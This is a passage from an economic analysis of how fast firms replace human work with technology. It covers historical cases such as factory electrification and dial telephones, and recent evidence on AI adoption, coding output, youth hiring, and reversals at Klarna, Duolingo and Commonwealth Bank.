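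Conditions changed after 1914. The real price of electricity from regional power companies fell substantially. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s hourly wages had risen 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices in a decade. Firms also built many new plants in the boom of the 1920s. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output grew by more than 5 per cent a year relative to labour and capital, after growing by less than 1 per cent a year for three decades.

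Some owners held out much longer. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that still used a motor to turn long shafts in 1962. Economists know how fast the country electrified, but much less about whether late adopters lost business to early ones. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that the original records of the manufacturing census no longer exist, so economists have few data on individual factories.

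### The operator at the centre

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine that could do this. AT&T ran unsuccessful trials of automatic switching in the early 1900s. It began recommending the technology for large cities in 1917 and installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service covered 32 per cent of its system by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but the last exchange did not convert until 1978.

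AT&T had good reasons to automate quickly. By the 1920s, it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half of its workforce. The complexity of their work also grew faster than the network, because doubling the number of subscribers roughly quadruples the number of possible connections. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. AT&T's engineers expected machines to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent. The company also had plenty of capital and made its own equipment.

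Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the early delay to the other parts of the telephone business that depended on operators. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. To manage without them, AT&T needed new telephones, directories and accounting methods, and sometimes new buildings. Callers in big cities had asked for exchanges by name, and they couldn't dial those names until AT&T assigned letters to the numbers. The company then had to teach the public to dial, which some customers resented.

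Feigenbaum and Gross also present a model in which automating one task can raise a firm's total costs even though it saves money on that task. Suppose every activity in a firm relies on call switching, and each would cost 1 before any savings. Automating the switching saves 0.1 per activity, and automating the rest saves another 0.1. The firm saves a further 0.15 per activity if both parts are manual or both are automatic, because they then fit together. An activity therefore costs 0.85 if everything is manual and 0.65 if everything is automatic. If a fully manual firm automates only the switching, the cost rises from 0.85 to 0.90, because the firm saves 0.1 on switching but loses the 0.15 saving from matching parts.

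Such a firm can't automate in small steps that each pay for themselves. It has to convert everything, and if the equipment costs too much, it stays manual. In this model, the first step of the gradual handover described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would lose money. But once conversion becomes worthwhile, the firm changes all its activities together, so a long period without visible change can end suddenly.

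Interdependence explains the delay before 1919 better than the delay over the next six decades, since AT&T eventually developed a standard procedure for converting an exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the later delay to small exchanges. The machine mainly kept costs from climbing as a local network grew, which wasn't a problem in towns with few subscribers. Those towns got dial service as the equipment improved and their populations grew. A handful of small independent companies had adopted Strowger's machine much earlier, often because they struggled to staff a rural switchboard day and night.

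AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this time, so few customers could leave if it was slow to adopt new equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged it to invest, because it could use the cost of the equipment to justify higher rates. We still can't tell from this case how long a firm with strong rivals would have taken. Electrification also took decades in industries with many firms, which suggests that competition doesn't remove such delays.

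Although the national change was slow, it could be abrupt for operators. Most of the cities that converted before 1940 were small enough to switch over all at once. In cities of up to 100,000 people, conversion reduced the number of operators by nearly half, and those who remained handled services such as long-distance and emergency calls. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, because office and service work grew. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working ten years later.

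Other technologies need little reorganisation. American farmers quickly adopted hybrid maize where it suited local conditions, because they could plant it without changing much else. Antibiotics spread fast among doctors for a similar reason. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, grouped computers with electric motors to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. Sceptics have argued that computers and electric motors spread in quite different ways, but *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* offers further evidence against this view.

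### When staff lose and owners don't know

Friction can also come from employees who would earn less. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), by David Atkin and colleagues, describes an experiment with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. The researchers invented a way of cutting the panels that wasted less material and gave it to a random group of firms. Nearly all the firms stood to profit, yet few were using it 15 months later.

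The firms mostly paid their cutters by the piece. The new method slowed the cutters down at first, so it lowered their pay, while the owner kept the whole saving in material. Some cutters misled owners about the method's value. The researchers then offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they had mastered the method. This payment was small for a firm, but it significantly increased adoption.

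In *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies*, Joshua Gans argues that opponents of a new technology usually face colleagues who want it. Suppose a firm has two divisions that each earn 6. A new technology would reduce the first division's earnings to 3 and raise the second's to 10, so the firm would earn 13 instead of 12. The division that doesn't get its way works less well, which costs the firm a fraction of the 3 that the first division loses if the firm adopts the technology, or of the 4 that the second misses out on if it doesn't.

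If the fraction is half for both divisions, the firm earns 11.5 by adopting and 10 by refusing, so it adopts, as it would have without the dispute. If the fraction is 90 per cent for the first division and 10 per cent for the second, the firm earns 10.3 by adopting and 11.6 by refusing, so it turns down a profitable technology. When the second division has more power to cause trouble, a firm may adopt a technology that lowers its profit. Gans suggests this might explain why Blockbuster, a chain of video rental shops, offered films over the internet before enough homes had fast connections, but he concedes that only a detailed history could show whether it does.

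In Sialkot, the owner had the most to gain but relied on the cutters to say whether the method worked. So the pressure for change that Gans expects was weak. Gans also assumes in his model that the head of the firm knows what the technology is worth.

Owners can miss a gain even when nobody misleads them. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. They concluded that lack of information was the main reason the firms had not adopted the better practices earlier. Badly managed firms had survived competition because limits on managers' time kept better firms from expanding.

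Neither experiment concerned a change that was harmful or designed mainly to replace workers. They have an advantage over the histories of electricity and the telephone because the researchers chose the technology before anyone knew whether it would spread. In both cases, the obstacle was cheap to remove once an outsider had identified it. Without an outsider, the firms might have continued as before for years.

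### Have adoption lags become shorter?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

This lag measures how late a technology reaches a country, and many firms there may still lack it long afterwards. Independent American companies were running Strowger's machines by 1904, 74 years before AT&T finished converting. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner after rich ones than they used to, but that the gap in how much the two groups use them has widened. Shorter lags therefore suggest that new methods reach most countries sooner, but not that most firms there adopt them quickly.

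### Does adoption come in bursts?

An average lag can also hide long pauses and sudden changes. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that almost all the loss of routine jobs in the United States since the 1980s happened in recessions. Routine jobs are those that follow set procedures, such as clerical and assembly work. A firm may put off replacing such workers while business is good, then dismiss them in a slump and not hire them back.

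Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) found supporting evidence in job advertisements. After the recession of 2007 to 2009, employers raised their skill requirements more in the cities it hit hardest. The difference lasted until at least the end of 2015 and coincided with more investment in equipment. If employers had only been taking advantage of a surplus of applicants, they would probably have relaxed the requirements as unemployment fell.

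But routine jobs may disappear in recessions for reasons unrelated to technology. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan point out that many of these jobs are in industries such as construction and manufacturing, which shrink most in a downturn. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that, after recent recessions, industries with more routine work regained jobs no more slowly than other industries. Other rich countries were also automating routine work, so the American pattern may have another cause.

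The older cases also differ from this pattern. Factories electrified fastest in the boom of the 1920s, when firms had money for new buildings, and the Depression slowed AT&T's conversion to dial. A recession gives firms a reason to cut staff but makes large investments harder to finance. Firms therefore seem more likely to adopt a technology in a slump if they already have the equipment or can get it cheaply.

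### Technologies that the law kept out

The clearest cases of a cheaper technology held back for decades involve legal bans. Karl Marx recounts one in *Capital*. The ribbon loom wove several ribbons at once, and town authorities feared it would put weavers out of work. An imperial edict banned it throughout Germany in 1685, and the emperor renewed the ban in 1719. Saxony did not openly permit the loom until 1765. The renewal suggests some weavers had ignored the first ban.

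New Jersey has kept a similar restriction for longer. It banned self-service petrol stations in 1949, officially because of the risk of fire, and the ban was still in force 75 years later. Oregon introduced a ban in 1951 and lifted it statewide in 2023. Self-service needs fewer attendants, and most other states have long allowed it.

New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol applied to every station in the state, so none could undercut the others by dismissing its attendants. The premise that firms that hold back must follow their rivals or fail therefore did not apply, except perhaps near the border, where stations had rivals under a different rule. Ribbons are easier to transport than a tank of petrol, so a German town that enforced the ban on ribbon looms risked losing sales to weavers elsewhere.

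In these six cases, friction clearly prevented adoption only in New Jersey. It delayed electric motors, dial telephones and the ribbon loom by decades. The experiments in Pakistan and India were too short to show whether firms would eventually have changed without help. Six cases are too few to show how often friction prevents adoption, especially since historians study electricity and the telephone because they transformed the economy. A machine that no one bought leaves few records, so prevention is probably more common than the histories suggest. The cases give much more support to the expectation that a cheaper method will eventually spread than to the efficiency assumption's claim that this happens quickly.

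## How fast are firms replacing human work with AI?

AI could spread faster than electric motors or dial telephones did, since a firm can start using it without new buildings or wiring. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of organisations using AI ranged from 18 to nearly 90 per cent. But a firm can use AI without giving it much work, producing more or cutting jobs. A ten-person accountancy firm counts as a user if one employee drafts emails with a chatbot. If AI takes over a tenth of the firm's work, output rises only if the staff do something useful with the time they save, and jobs disappear only if the owner decides she needs fewer people.

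### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on this survey, found that 18 per cent of firms used it in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Large firms were more likely to use it, so those 18 per cent employed 32 per cent of workers. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that between 20 and 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months.

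Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services"; it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only for advertising could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the employment-weighted share at 11 per cent in autumn 2025, using the old question, and reported that it had recently fallen. The new question gave 32 per cent within a few months, but most of that jump probably comes from the wording. Poleg gives a similar warning with his chart of the Census figures in *Firms using AI*.

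Surveys of other groups give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census result with a survey of individuals. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, covers a survey of executives that the US National Bureau of Economic Research released. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, draws on a survey of people at all levels of organisations. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs surveyed business owners who had been through its own training programme. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reproduces the findings of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

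| Source of the figure | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms of all sizes | 18% |
| Allen | US individuals, about generative AI at work | 41% |
| Texas Border Business | US small businesses | 66% |
| @IT | Executives of about 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| The Tribune | 2,473 owners from Goldman Sachs's programme | 86% |
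| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in organisations, many of them large | Nearly 90% |

The estimates vary partly because the surveys reached different kinds of firms. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenues above $1 billion, though such organisations are a tiny fraction of all firms. Owners who sign up for a bank's training programme are probably keener on new methods than most owners. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, and the Chamber campaigns against regulation that its members find costly, so both also have an interest in showing that AI is already important to business.

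These figures also don't measure how much work AI does. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28 per cent never used it. Of the small businesses using AI in Goldman Sachs's survey, only 18 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

The McKinsey survey comes closer to measuring replacement because it covers agents, AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a task themselves. The share of large organisations using agents beyond experiments and pilots rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 per cent. These figures still include organisations that use agents in only one department, and no more than about 12 per cent of respondents reported such use in any one business function.

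If firms that held back on AI quickly lost business, small firms should have been hurrying to catch up. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 21 per cent of the firms that rarely or never used AI reported falling revenue in 2025, compared with 9 per cent of frequent users, which is some sign that holding back is risky. But growing firms may also have more money and time to try new tools, and PYMNTS accepts that the figures don't show whether AI use or growth came first.

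### From more code to more software

Software development offers the best data on what happens to output when firms adopt AI, because programmers' tools record every change they make. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

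The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Little changed when the officer announced the goal. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing with practice.

AI accounts for only part of the doubling, because other changes at the company also affected everyone's output. He and colleagues compared developers with their co-workers in the same months and attributed an increase of about 46 per cent to AI. Two other methods put the average effect at only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither estimate is statistically reliable, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it paid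 for the tools without limits and encouraged its engineers to experiment with them.

Human reviewers couldn't keep up, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving each with twice as many to check. The company responded mostly by letting software do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but this measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed or that take years to matter.

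The number of pull requests can rise without a matching rise in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. After adopting all three, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 per cent, and releases, the versions packaged for use, by 30 per cent.

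Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people who check and publish it. Suppose code and human review matter equally (these weights are an illustration). Output is then

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

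where X is the amount of code, H is the amount of review, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent, which is almost the most that any amount of code could add. But if review capacity doubles along with the code, output doubles too. Progress in writing code can therefore have little effect for years and a large one soon after someone automates the review, as in Feigenbaum and Gross's model of telephone switching.

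Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four online marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to find the good ones. These data don't cover software that companies write for themselves, which may account for some of the gain. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI.

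Most firms do not report higher profits from AI. Eighty per cent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. In the four-country survey, 89 per cent of executives reported no effect on productivity over the three years to 2025. AI can save a firm money without raising its profits if rivals adopt the same tools and cut their prices, because the savings then go to customers. But the executives' answers suggest that most firms had little to pass on.

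### Fewer job losses than executives expected

Firms have predicted their use of AI better than its effect on their workforce. According to the Federal Reserve, about 9 per cent of firms in the Census survey at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June use had reached that level. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, 14 per cent reported that it had, while two thirds reported little or no change, but 39 per cent still expected cuts in the year ahead.

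In the four-country survey, more than 90 per cent of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firms between 2023 and 2025. The executives expected AI to reduce jobs by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same question expected it to increase jobs by 0.5 per cent.

Survey wording also matters for questions about jobs. The Chamber reports that 47 per cent of small businesses say AI is creating jobs and 6 per cent say it allows them to cut staff. In Goldman Sachs's survey, 6 per cent of owners using AI had cut staff because of it and 5 per cent had added staff. The figures for cuts match, but the Chamber's figure for new jobs is about nine times as high, perhaps because some of its respondents were describing the economy instead of their own firm.

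Firms can also replace human work with AI by hiring fewer people, which is cheaper than dismissing workers and less likely to provoke a dispute. Small firms in the PYMNTS survey were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2026) also found layoffs uncommon. It found that some firms had hired fewer people because of AI and others had hired more to help them use it, but retraining remained the most common response.

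A hiring slowdown most affects people looking for their first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with employment in June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Just over half of that gap comes from the fall in the more exposed occupations, and the remainder from growth in the others.

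Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent. The gap for young workers came mainly from reduced hiring. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

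### Was it AI or remote work?

In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming blames remote work for the fall in junior hiring, because the fall seems to have begun about six months before ChatGPT's release. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so training them costs more when everyone works from home. Economists at the New York Fed estimate in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) that remote work explains 64 per cent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports in *Class of 2026* (2026) that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

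Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they control for remote work. They also found that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and fell below it afterwards. The gap has kept widening, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent, and an increase in remote work during the pandemic doesn't easily explain a gap that was still growing in 2026. The two sides also measure different outcomes, since one looks at employment in exposed occupations and the other at unemployment. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and becomes a waiter widens the gap without adding to unemployment. Remote work could therefore explain most of the rise in unemployment while AI reduced hiring in some occupations.

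Danish data suggest a smaller effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. But their data ended in 2024, before most firms had access to capable agents, and the study is likely to miss people whom firms never hired because it measures pay and hours among people with jobs.

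It is also unclear how many of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI were caused by it. An executive may dismiss staff because software already does their work, because she expects it soon will, or because sales have fallen and blaming AI sounds better to investors. The announcement can be the same in all three cases, so a count of announcements may exaggerate AI's effect. The count may also understate the effect, because it omits jobs that firms stopped advertising. Since the payroll data show no general rise in departures from jobs exposed to AI, mass layoffs have probably not been the main way AI has reduced employment so far.

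### Does AI remove the frictions that slowed earlier technologies?

People who expect rapid replacement can accept all these figures and still argue that AI differs from earlier machines. They point out that its price is falling, that it can help install itself, and that new firms can build their operations around it from the start.

Firms are spending more on AI even though its price has fallen. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and firms' use of tokens has grown faster than the price per token has dropped. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, which is little compared with an engineer's salary. But one in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

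The claim that AI can install itself matters more, because integration costs slowed the adoption of electric motors and dial telephones for decades. An agent that can read old code, connect it to a new system and test the result would reduce those costs. So far, however, agents have helped least with old code, where integration is hardest. At He's company, developers' output rose by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

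New firms avoid this problem, as newcomers did when factories electrified. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), an unfinished paper, models an economy in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms can afford it first and take business from others. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of that business back. In the model, this shift begins when about 15 per cent of firms use AI, a level the United States has already passed. If the model is right, pressure on established firms should now be growing. But McKinsey's respondents report that large organisations have pulled further ahead in using agents. The new apps that few people use also suggest that AI helps firms launch products more than it helps them find customers.

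The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use those products, and reorganising work around them. AI researchers can invent methods quickly without speeding up the reorganisation of work, which depends on how fast organisations and laws change. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

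They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the software company Epic sold to hospitals. It performed well in the company's own tests, but researchers who checked it in use found that it missed two thirds of cases. A hospital that relies on such a tool may be liable for harm caused by its mistakes, so it has good reason to keep doctors checking the results, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

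Programmers have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Newer tools don't seem to have solved this. Demirer and colleagues found that with autocomplete, commits rose by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, more than a quarter as much. With agents added, commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, only a sixth as much.

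Reorganisation also seems to matter as much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In McKinsey's survey, 6 per cent of respondents credited AI with significant value and at least 5 per cent of operating profit. Nearly three quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. A survey can't show whether the redesign produced the profit, but the history of factory electrification also suggests that reorganisation matters.

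The weak point in the case for slow change is its assumption that people will keep checking the work. When review became the bottleneck at He's company, managers automated it rather than wait for more reviewers or slow the programmers down. Within months of announcing the goal, the company had software reviewing more pull requests than people did. In Critch's story, boards give up supervising their automated chief executives for the same reason. A software company can take this risk more easily than a hospital, since it can usually undo a bad change within hours. Replacement is therefore likely to move fastest in work where mistakes are easy to reverse, which includes much of the office work that beginners do.

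## Can customers and workers make firms reverse course?

Replacing customer service staff is harder to undo than changing software, because a firm may lose customers before it notices a problem, and dismissed workers may have found other jobs by the time it wants them back. If these losses exceed the savings, the fourth premise of the efficiency assumption fails, because the firm that made the change bears the harm. Since 2024, a lender, a language app and a bank have each reversed part of a plan to replace people with AI, though all three still use AI.

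### Klarna hires people again

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a chatbot that handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and, by the company's own estimate, did the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that relying on AI had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). TechSpot quotes his promise to customers that "there will be always a human if you want".

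The chatbot took on more work after this announcement. By November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to figures from Siemiatkowski reported by Customer Experience Dive (2025). Klarna's own workforce shrank from 5,527 people in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, mainly because the company stopped replacing people who left (Entrepreneur, *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*). A later Entrepreneur article, *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, gives a starting figure of about 7,000 and also mentions layoffs. By either count, Klarna lost roughly half its staff.

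Siemiatkowski expects Klarna's workforce to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030. He says about 20 per cent of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, it would have about 1,920 employees after two years, so his forecast leaves room for some hiring. Under that forecast, Klarna would still be automating more of its work.

The 700 agents in the original announcement didn't work for Klarna. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company bought customer service from large outside providers. Klarna could therefore reduce this work by ordering less of it, without dismissing anyone, and the agents had no employment contract with Klarna to defend. Klarna's later recruiting didn't necessarily restore the old jobs either. Siemiatkowski described the arrangement for new recruits as an "Uber type of setup" (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*).

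The savings were modest for a company of this size. When Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors that the chatbot had saved $39 million in 2024 by doing the work of more than 800 people. That is less than $49,000 per agent replaced, and The Information called the total "pitifully small". The full year's saving was only about 5 per cent of Klarna's revenue in the last quarter of 2024, so losing even a small share of its customers could have cancelled much of the gain.

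Klarna doesn't seem to have lost many customers. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 38 per cent higher than a year earlier. It lost $26 million that quarter, but analysts quoted in Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth hikes costs* (2026) attributed the weak results mainly to the costs of processing payments and borrowing money. In the third quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) had 122 million active consumers, 7 per cent more than a year before, and 12 per cent more revenue. These totals can't show how many people left because of the chatbot, or how many more would have joined without it. But Klarna seems to have hired people to protect its reputation for service rather than to stop a visible loss of customers.

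### Duolingo's users complain, and mostly stay

Duolingo, a language-learning app, faced a backlash from users after its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, published a memo in April 2025 declaring the company "AI-first". Duolingo would stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and teams could hire more people only if they couldn't automate more of their work. Von Ahn wrote that he would rather "move with urgency and take occasional small hits on quality" than act slowly and miss the opportunity. People announced on social media that they would boycott the app (Customer Experience Dive, 2025).

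Von Ahn later said he had not given enough context. He told the New York Times that Duolingo had never laid off full-time employees and didn't plan to, although Fortune (2025) noted that the number of contractors would still vary with the company's needs. In 2026, according to *Duolingo CEO Says They've Stopped Tracking Employees' AI Use for Performance Reviews* (2026), he also dropped the memo's rule that made AI use part of employees' performance reviews, but neither concession promised the contractors any work.

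Duolingo publishes how many people use its app each day, so anyone can check whether users carried out their threats.

| Quarter | Daily users | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | | about 60% |
| October to December 2024 | 40.5 million | 51% |
| April to June 2025 (just after the memo) | | 40% |
| October to December 2025 | 52.7 million | 30% |
| April to June 2026 | | 23% |
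| July to September 2026 | 64.9 million | 29% |

Von Ahn accepted that his comments had reduced growth in the second quarter of 2025, and Customer Experience Dive (2026) dates the start of the slowdown to that quarter. But growth had already fallen from about 60 to 51 per cent during 2024, before he wrote the memo. In a letter to shareholders attached to Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), he blamed the slowdown on the company's size and its growing use of advertisements and prompts to subscribe.

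Percentages also exaggerate the slowdown, because the same number of new users is a smaller share of a larger total. Duolingo gained about 13.7 million daily users in 2024 and 12.2 million in 2025. If it would otherwise have repeated its 2024 gain, the memo reduced its daily users by at most 1.5 million, out of more than 50 million. The reduction could be larger if Duolingo would otherwise have gained more than in 2024.

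In 2026 Duolingo decided to show users fewer advertisements and prompts, which it estimated would cost it more than $50 million in sales. It also planned to offer video calls with an AI character to about ten times as many learners. Growth recovered in the third quarter, with people joining faster even though the app contained more AI than before. Duolingo (2026) credited its focus on better teaching and on attracting users. The calls for a boycott were a poor guide to what users as a whole would do, though some of the people who made them may have left for good while people who had never heard of the memo signed up.

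Duolingo's share price is even weaker evidence of a backlash. It fell by 81 per cent in about a year, but the fall began from a peak in May 2025, the month after the memo. Investors also had other reasons to sell. In February 2026, for example, the company forecast sales growth of around 11 per cent for that year, though it believed its old strategy could have achieved nearly 20 per cent.

### A bank's staff dispute its figures

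The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 call-centre jobs after pressure from employees. It had announced the cuts in July 2025, saying that a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone (National Technology News, *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*). The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

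In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that the affected staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank or leave. The 45 jobs were half of the 90 the bank had planned to cut, according to Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025). The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, called the result "no victory lap" because she expected the bank to keep trying to replace people, American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports.

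The union's best argument was that the bot didn't save the work the bank had claimed. Workers at the bank seem to have known before their managers that the bot wasn't paying off, whereas workers in the football factories of Sialkot misled the owners about a method that would have been profitable. The bank's case is better evidence against the first premise, that the change lowers the adopter's full cost, than against the fourth. If calls really had fallen by 2,000 a week, the union would probably have found it much harder to save the jobs, even with the same tribunal.

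The tribunal mattered too, because the bank had to defend its figures to someone outside the company. Klarna's outsourced agents and Duolingo's contractors had no comparable way to challenge a decision by a company that didn't employ them. Of the three groups, only the bank's workers, who had a union and permanent jobs, clearly kept their work.

### How often do firms reverse?

In July 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* cited a CNBC report that around half of the companies that had replaced employees with AI later made a costly reversal and rehired people. This suggests that managers often overestimate what AI can do. An IBM survey that Ivanova describes also suggests this, since it found that only one in four AI projects had delivered the return the company expected.

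But a company can rehire some people and still employ far fewer than before, as Klarna does. A count of reversals treats a firm that brings back five of 500 workers the same as one that brings back all of them. It also leaves out firms that cut jobs by not filling vacancies, which surveys suggest is the more common method. These figures also don't show that customers or workers forced the companies to change course. Many projects may have failed because the software didn't work well enough, and better software could revive them.

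A firm can also harm itself by not hiring. According to IBTimes UK, IBM found that hiring fewer beginners had left it short of experienced staff several years later. It is now recruiting more young people and changing their jobs to include work with AI. Such a shortage appears too late to prevent the original decision. A firm may also hope to avoid it by hiring people its rivals have trained. If its rivals all do the same, the whole industry runs short, and each firm suffers only part of the harm caused by its own decision.

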